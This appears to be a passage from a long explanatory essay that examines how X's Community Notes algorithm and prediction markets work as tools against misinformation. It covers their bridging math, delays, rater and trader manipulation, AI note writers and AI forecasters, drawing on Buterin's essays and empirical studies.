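For note A, the model has to satisfy 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.9 for the first group and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.1 for the second. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.30. Both groups rate note B the same, so its position is zero and i_n is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. Group size does not appear in these equations, so increasing the majority from 80 people to 8,000 would not change i_n for either note. In the real system, group size matters somewhat more because of the penalty.

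The threshold was 0.40 in the early published version, and Selvam and colleagues give the same figure in 2026. A note now also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the axis, and in practice about ten ratings in total. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways. A note that does badly on these checks stays hidden unless it gathers more ratings.

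### Buterin's 2023 analysis

Buterin examined the system in *What do I think about Community Notes?* (August 2023) and called it the closest thing to "crypto values" that he had seen in the mainstream world. An algorithm picks the notes, not a panel of experts. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can run the algorithm and check that its output matches what appears on the site. Buterin thought this came surprisingly close to credible neutrality, his term for a mechanism that people can see is fair from how it works. Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter’s Community Notes* reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, and the company's vice president of product both promoted the essay.

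Buterin thought the cleverest part was the product of the two positions. It accounts for whatever makes one group like a note and another dislike it, leaving i_n to measure what both groups like. When he read notes from the two ends of the axis, he found that the ends closely matched the political left and right, although nobody had programmed that division. He concluded that the same method could identify the main political divide in another culture and find agreement across it.

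Buterin was less comfortable with the complexity. The central formula is short, but the code ran to more than 6,000 lines because X had added many rules. One raised the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 if many raters criticized a note for the same reason. He called this an engineer's algorithm, the product of trial and error. He contrasted it with economists' algorithms, such as the formula behind Gitcoin Grants, which are ideally simple enough for somebody to prove a limit on the damage a manipulator can do. Community Notes had no such proof, so people would have to learn from experience how well it resisted manipulation.

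### Few notes appear, and many appear late

Most notes never reach the public. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X published 8.3% of the notes that contributors submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note got a published one. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, puts that share lower, at 9%.

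Many proposed notes are opinions or add nothing, so a low share isn't necessarily a failure. But good notes also go unseen. CCDH (2024), a group that campaigns against online hate, judged that X was not showing 74% of the accurate notes in its sample. On the day of the 2024 US election, Poynter (2024) looked at 849 notes on popular posts about it and found that raters had judged only 24 helpful.

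Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew in advance which notes were good. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes and neither group was polarized, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40% under every condition they tried. This suggests that the algorithm works well with enough ratings, and that a shortage of them is a large part of the problem.

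Ratings also take time. *Beyond the Crowd*, a 2025 study of 30,000 notes on health, found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before the note got a verdict. Corrections were often available much sooner. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), more than 99% of the misleading posts studied had received a correcting reply before the first note. But the crowd had not rated those replies, and a reader would have had to find them among all the others.

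Once a note appears on a post, the post spreads considerably less. Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), compared posts that received notes with synthetic controls, which are weighted blends of similar posts without notes. Reposts fell by 46% after the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

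These figures describe what happens after a note appears, and most of the people who see a post may already have seen it by then. If 80% of reposts happen before the note, a 46% cut in the rest prevents only about 9% of the total. In July 2026 Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). This could help make up for the delay if the messages go to people who saw the post before the note appeared.

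Notes do not seem to make the people they correct post less misleading material. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 misleading posts that received a public note with about as many similar posts whose notes stayed hidden. Users who had been publicly corrected went on to post misleading material at about the same rate as those who had not. The four-year review also reports that notes increase moral outrage in replies by 16%, which conflicts with Buterin's hope that the tool will stop an AI from turning people against each other.

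### Is it neutral, and can people game it?

On February 20, 2025, Musk complained that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments and legacy media." He was writing about the war in Ukraine, according to *Fact-checking or Community Notes?*, an article from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had cited X's success as a reason for Meta to adopt the same approach.

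There is good evidence that people try to game Community Notes, and the best-documented culprits are Telegram channels rather than governments or newspapers. The Columbia Journalism Review described one called Shadow of Ezra, with over 160,000 subscribers, that had posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine. A correcting note became public after about three hours. The channel then asked its followers to vote against the note, which was no longer public about a day later. Other raters might have turned against the note anyway, but the researchers found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and another.

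Suppressing a note is probably easier than getting a bad one published, because it only requires preventing agreement among raters. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated groups making up 5–20% of raters could keep targeted helpful notes hidden. About 1.3 million people have rated notes on X, so 5% would be 65,000 people, though far fewer could dominate the ratings on a single obscure note. Smaller systems are more exposed. Meta had about 70,000 contributors in 2025, and 5% of them would be 3,500 people.

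A coordinated group can also fake agreement. The algorithm infers people's views from their past ratings, so members can pose as people who disagree and then support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with real data from X. Among notes scoring below the median, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% over the threshold. The simulation covered only the core formula, leaving out X's other safeguards and the extra ratings a note attracts once it is public.

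X added a new check before the paper came out. The check recalculates each note's score using only the ratings that X asked contributors to give, and hides the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. Attackers can no longer rely on sending all their accounts to one note, because X decides whom it asks. The episode supports Buterin's case for openness, because the published code and data let outsiders find the weakness. However, the same code and data also help attackers, and the new check makes an already complicated algorithm more complex.

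Even without any conspiracy, some raters have far more influence than others. Nudo and colleagues analyzed about 184 million ratings and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of them. When they reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 public notes lost their status. That is only 3% of the notes, but it is a large effect for ten people out of 1.3 million. It doesn't show that the ten were biased, because many of those notes may have been good ones that barely had enough support.

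The same researchers found that the most active raters were also the most partisan. They estimated each rater's politics from whether that rater supported or opposed notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. But a fair-minded rater who thought one party posted more falsehoods would also look partisan by this measure. Earlier research found that contributors flag Republican posts as misleading significantly more often than Democratic ones, and that rater bias and the makeup of the user base could not fully explain the gap. A neutral procedure can produce lopsided results if the parties behave differently, but the algorithm cannot prove that this is the reason, and people on the losing side may reasonably ask for proof.

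### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. People still rate the notes, and an AI note has to pass the same tests as any other. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026, covered the first seven months, when AI programs wrote 7.4% of all notes. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The median wait for a verdict was about six hours for both, so AI had not yet made the voting faster.

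AI's share of notes then grew quickly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own program, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. By September, the daily number of published notes, human and AI combined, was 86% higher than before the first AI writers joined.

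The program looks for posts where users have requested a note or otherwise questioned the claim. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of X's chatbot, Grok, then research the claims and write drafts, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem to be failing, to avoid wasting volunteers' time.

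This is a sensible way to use scarce ratings, and it directly addresses the shortage of notes. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no human-written proposal, so many of these corrections might not otherwise exist.

But the program is designed to win raters' approval, which is not quite the same as correcting the most important falsehoods. Its first filter discards most of the posts in its largest feed, including about a quarter of those on which a human note later succeeded. Some of the discarded posts have had few viewers, and others are presumably divisive, so agreement on them is hard to predict. And if raters on both sides share a mistaken belief, a model trained on their ratings will tend to learn it.

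The arrangement is also in tension with Buterin's wish to spread power. Renée DiResta, a researcher who built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterm elections, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate the system. She also says that X's owner frequently amplifies conspiracy theories about elections. In the program's defense, X has published the code for its AI writers, which get no special access and face the same limits as outside writers. Volunteers can still reject the AI notes, but they can only rate notes that someone has proposed, so a company that writes half the published notes has considerable influence over which claims get corrected.

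### Meta's version

Meta ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and began testing Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that March. The University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes* reproduces Meta's rule, which also requires agreement among contributors who normally disagree. In the first months, contributors wrote about 15,000 notes and Meta published about 6% of them, or roughly 900 across the three platforms.

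Truong and colleagues had to use X's algorithm for their simulations because Meta does not give researchers access to its data. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun Meta's decisions the way Buterin could rerun X's, and the openness of X's system was much of what he admired. Replacing professional fact-checkers may also weaken the notes, because contributors often cite their work. A platform that stops paying for fact-checking may leave its volunteers with less to cite. The Princeton researchers see community notes and professional fact-checking as complementary.

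### When one side rejects a true note

The system's main limit is that its algorithm measures agreement, and people do not always agree on what is true. More ratings and faster AI would not remove this limit. In the simplified example above, a note that every rater on one side approves will stay hidden unless more than 20% of the other side approve it too. If nearly everyone on one side rejects a correction because the falsehood matters to them, the public will never see the correction, however good its sources are. Someone using AI to spread falsehoods could exploit this by choosing claims that one side is already determined to defend.

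Critics made this complaint early on. In Poynter (2023), the fact-checking specialist Alex Mahadevan said that 60% of the most-rated notes were not public, and that these notes were on the posts that most needed them. He concluded that crowdsourced fact-checking of this kind was "essentially non-existent."

Buterin addressed the complaint in his essay, saying he would rather let ten misleading posts go without a note than have one post carry an unfair one. This echoes the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He argued that years of fact-checking by confident experts had produced widespread distrust of fact-checking, and that institutions both sides respect at least somewhat are worth having. He thought such institutions must make far more errors of omission than unfair judgments to keep that respect.

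The evidence on published notes mostly supports Buterin. Allen and colleagues studied notes about Covid vaccines, a highly divisive subject, and found that 97% were entirely accurate. Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted notes explaining the problem more than generic warning labels. So a published note is probably worth believing. But readers may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true, when it may only mean that the raters could not agree.

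## Prediction markets: can betting inform the public?

Community Notes can't show readers a note until enough volunteers have rated it. A prediction market, the other tool Buterin relies on most, produces a probability estimate as soon as people trade, and it pays traders to correct the estimate when it is wrong.

The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 60 cents, people read the price as a 60% chance. A trader with good reason to think the true chance is 75% can buy at 60 cents and expect to make 15 cents per contract. Buying pushes the price up, and the trader can keep buying at an expected profit until the price nears 75 cents. Someone who thinks 60% is too high can buy the opposite contract, which pays if the event doesn't happen.

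Someone who bets a million dollars moves the price more than someone who bets ten, so the price is not a poll of what traders believe. It can also stay wrong. *How AI will save prediction markets* points out that a year-long contract ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere, so even a good forecaster may not bet to correct an error.

### Info finance

Buterin published *From prediction markets to info finance* in November 2024, days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. He described Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange, as a betting site for the people who trade on it and a news site for everyone else. Before the vote, Polymarket put Trump's chance of winning at about 60%, while other sources put it at 50%. Buterin did not find this very impressive. He was more struck by election night, when Polymarket had Trump above 95% while many commentators were still encouraging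 hopes of a Harris win.

Buterin thought Venezuela was a better example. After its disputed election that July, he assumed that the protests would fail as usual. Then he saw that people had bet over $100,000 on a market where the price implied a 23% chance that Nicolás Maduro would fall. Maduro stayed in power, but the price led Buterin to read about a serious protest movement he would otherwise have ignored.

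Buterin reads prediction market charts alongside the news. He is suspicious of a sensational story that has not moved the price, and when a price suddenly jumps, he looks for the reason. He does not recommend trusting the charts on their own, because if everyone did, anyone with enough money could manipulate them.

Buterin uses the term "info finance" for starting with a fact one wants to know and designing a market to reveal it. Many of the questions he has in mind are small, and no skilled person will spend a day studying one to earn a few hundred dollars. He proposes using AI traders, which could analyze questions so cheaply that even a market with $10 in trades might produce fairly good information.

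### A market on every post

Buterin would use such small markets to speed up Community Notes. According to Coinlive, he suggested opening one whenever somebody publishes a post, with AI models and bots betting small amounts on whether it needs a note. It would work roughly like this:

1. A market opens on whether raters will eventually approve a note on the post.
2. AI traders check the claim, estimate how raters will react, and bet within minutes.
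3. If the price is high enough, the platform shows a note early, presumably with a label to say that it is provisional.
4. When the raters reach a verdict, the traders who predicted it collect their winnings.

Somebody has to pay the traders for their trouble. The economist Robin Hanson, whose ideas Buterin draws on, invented a way to do this called the logarithmic market scoring rule. The example below is not Buterin's, but it shows what his proposal might cost. A sponsor funds a program that always offers to trade. If traders hold Y shares in "yes" and N shares in "no", the program calculates

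C = b · ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and charges for each trade the amount by which it raises C. The number b determines how much money it takes to move the price. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can never lose more than b · ln 2, so with b = $2 the most a post can cost is about $1.39.

Suppose an AI trader estimates an 80% chance that raters will approve the note. To move the price from 50% to 80%, it must buy 2 · ln 4, or 2.77, "yes" shares, which cost 2 · ln 2.5, or $1.83. The trader gains $0.94 if raters approve the note and loses the $1.83 if they don't. If 80% is right, its expected profit is about $0.39.

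That would pay for the research. Forethought's *Design Sketches* estimates that an AI check of a post costs roughly 1 to 10 cents. But a platform could buy that check without a market, and X already uses a model to predict which posts will get a public note. A market would cost more, so its openness has to be worth the extra money. Anyone could enter a better model and earn money from it, and the platform would not choose whose model to believe.

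Traders would be predicting whether a note gets approved, which depends on attention as well as merit, so a smart trader would bet against a good note on an obscure post. Showing a note early would also attract more ratings, which could change the result. If one political side is bound to reject a true correction, accurate traders will predict that it will fail, and readers will still not see it.

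### How accurate are the prices?

The 2024 election gave prediction markets their best publicity. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared market prices over the last month of the campaign with poll-based forecasts. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In the national race, Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and three other markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

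This is less decisive than it sounds, because the difference is roughly that between giving Trump a 50% chance and giving him 58%, and the comparison rests on one election. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but polling errors in different states tend to go the same way, so these are not seven independent tests.

The study, which used data supplied by Kalshi, is more informative about who sets the price. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their neighborhoods. This weakens the criticism that young men who like gambling can't represent the electorate, although Kalshi's election traders were indeed 86% male and half were under 30. The market did badly where hardly anyone traded. A poll-based model clearly beat Kalshi in 24 House races that together attracted less than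 $250,000. This suggests that $10 markets would also do badly unless AI traders can replace the missing people.

Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, judged the markets' performance in the same election less favorably. They examined more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of the markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Yet Crane and Strumpf had found PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, less accurate than the bigger markets. The exchanges listed different questions, which may partly explain why the findings conflict. Clinton and Huang also found different prices for identical contracts on different exchanges, so at least one of the prices had to be wrong.

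Some errors in market prices are predictable enough for readers to correct. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of 353 million trades, found that prices on political questions stay too close to 50%. Candidates trading at 70 cents therefore tend to win more than 70% of the time.

### Manipulation and fake volume

In theory, manipulators lose money to the traders who correct the price. In the $2 market above, someone who wanted to keep a note hidden could push a correct price of 80% down to 20% for $2.77. They should expect to lose about $1.66 of that, and a trader who pushed the price back should expect to gain the same amount.

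Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether traders seeking a profit correct a manipulated price. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people traded with a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. The researchers randomly pushed prices up by five points, pushed them down by five points, or left them alone. The resulting ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, the effect was smaller but remained visible for the six days that the researchers could track every market.

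Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, and probably also where the forecasting site Metaculus published its own estimate. The average market had only 27 traders, so the experiment is poor evidence about presidential election markets but much better evidence about the small markets Buterin wants. Bots already did a large part of the trading on Manifold and did not reverse the effects of the manipulation, though today's AI traders are far more capable than the bots of early 2024. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a manipulation lasted longer when traders treated the price as evidence. An AI trader that looked at the price before making its own estimate would make the same mistake.

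People can also suspect manipulation where there is none. When large bets on Trump moved prices on Polymarket in 2024, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was manipulating the market. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

Sethi then helped study wash trading, a kind of deception that is easier to document, in which colluding accounts buy from and sell to each other to inflate the recorded volume. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for accounts that kept closing their positions and dealt mostly with other accounts doing the same. They classified nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading, with a peak of almost 60% in December 2024. Polymarket charged no fees, and many users expected it to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency.

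*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) gives a much lower figure, a median of 0.97% across 600 markets. This figure counts only accounts that traded with themselves or quickly reversed a trade with the same partner, so the paper presents it as a minimum.

Wash trades don't have to move the price, but they make it look as if more people support it. Buterin took the Venezuelan market seriously partly because of its $100,000 in trading volume. There is no sign that anyone faked that volume, but he could not have told from the chart if someone had.

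### Insiders and disputed results

In July 2026, news broke that a White House teleprompter operator had made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say. *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026), a newsletter post by someone who had helped build the intellectual case for these markets, used the story to explain how they can fail. An insider's bets make the price more accurate, which helps people who read it for information. But if every trader has to wonder whether the person on the other side of the bet already knows the answer, honest traders may leave, and then nobody corrects the price when no insider is trading.

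Insider betting is worse when the insider can change the outcome. Stanford Law School's *Prediction Markets* (2026) mentions this danger and reports that federal appeals courts disagree about whether states may regulate or ban prediction market contracts.

A market also needs somebody to decide what happened. In 2025 Polymarket users bet on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA settle disputes by voting in proportion to their holdings, and they decided that he had not worn one. Ethereum's Carbonvote also had the weakness of weighting votes by wealth. Markets on Community Notes would largely avoid this problem, because X's algorithm gives each note a definite status.

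### AI forecasters

AI traders were mostly a hope when Buterin wrote his essay, but by late 2026 AI forecasters were about as good as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a Metaculus contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), which compared AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024.

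Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had reliably improved on the market price they were given. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* accepts reports of AIs making large profits on prediction markets. Both can be true, because a benchmark requires an answer to every question, while a trader can wait for a price that looks badly wrong.

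In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did. This suggests a market could help by identifying which bots deserve attention, which it does automatically because bad forecasters lose their money. It would help less if most of the traders ran on the same few models and made the same mistakes.

### Most of the money goes elsewhere

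Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) found that about 90% of Kalshi's volume was sports betting, and over 80% of Polymarket's was on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Its author judged 6,797 of the roughly 194,000 markets on the two exchanges to be potentially useful. The median volume of such markets had fallen from $81,000 around the 2024 election to $42,000.

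Health questions did especially badly. Kalshi's weekly Covid markets averaged only $8,000. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them put the chance that German cases would pass 35,000 at 3%, and cases went on to pass that number. Unlike the markets in Buterin's 2042 story, this one failed to predict a wave, even in the middle of a pandemic.

The article's author, who runs an AI forecasting company, expects most people to ask a chatbot about the future rather than check a prediction market. Unlike a market price, a chatbot can explain its forecast and answer follow-up questions. But its answer comes from a single company, and nobody else sees it. A public price gives people who distrust each other the same number to argue about, which is probably the best remaining reason to count markets as info-defense.

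Buterin has become less happy with prediction markets. In February 2026, he wrote that he was "starting to worry" about their dependence on uninformed speculators and their drift toward sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*. As an investor in Polymarket, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. He wanted the exchanges to turn to hedging, with AI helping people protect themselves against changes in the prices of what they buy.

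Hedgers could replace gamblers as the source of informed traders' profits because, like people who buy insurance, they will accept a small expected loss in return for protection. Their markets would produce good forecasts of rents and food prices. But few people need to hedge against a misleading post, so a sponsor would still have to pay for the markets on Community Notes.
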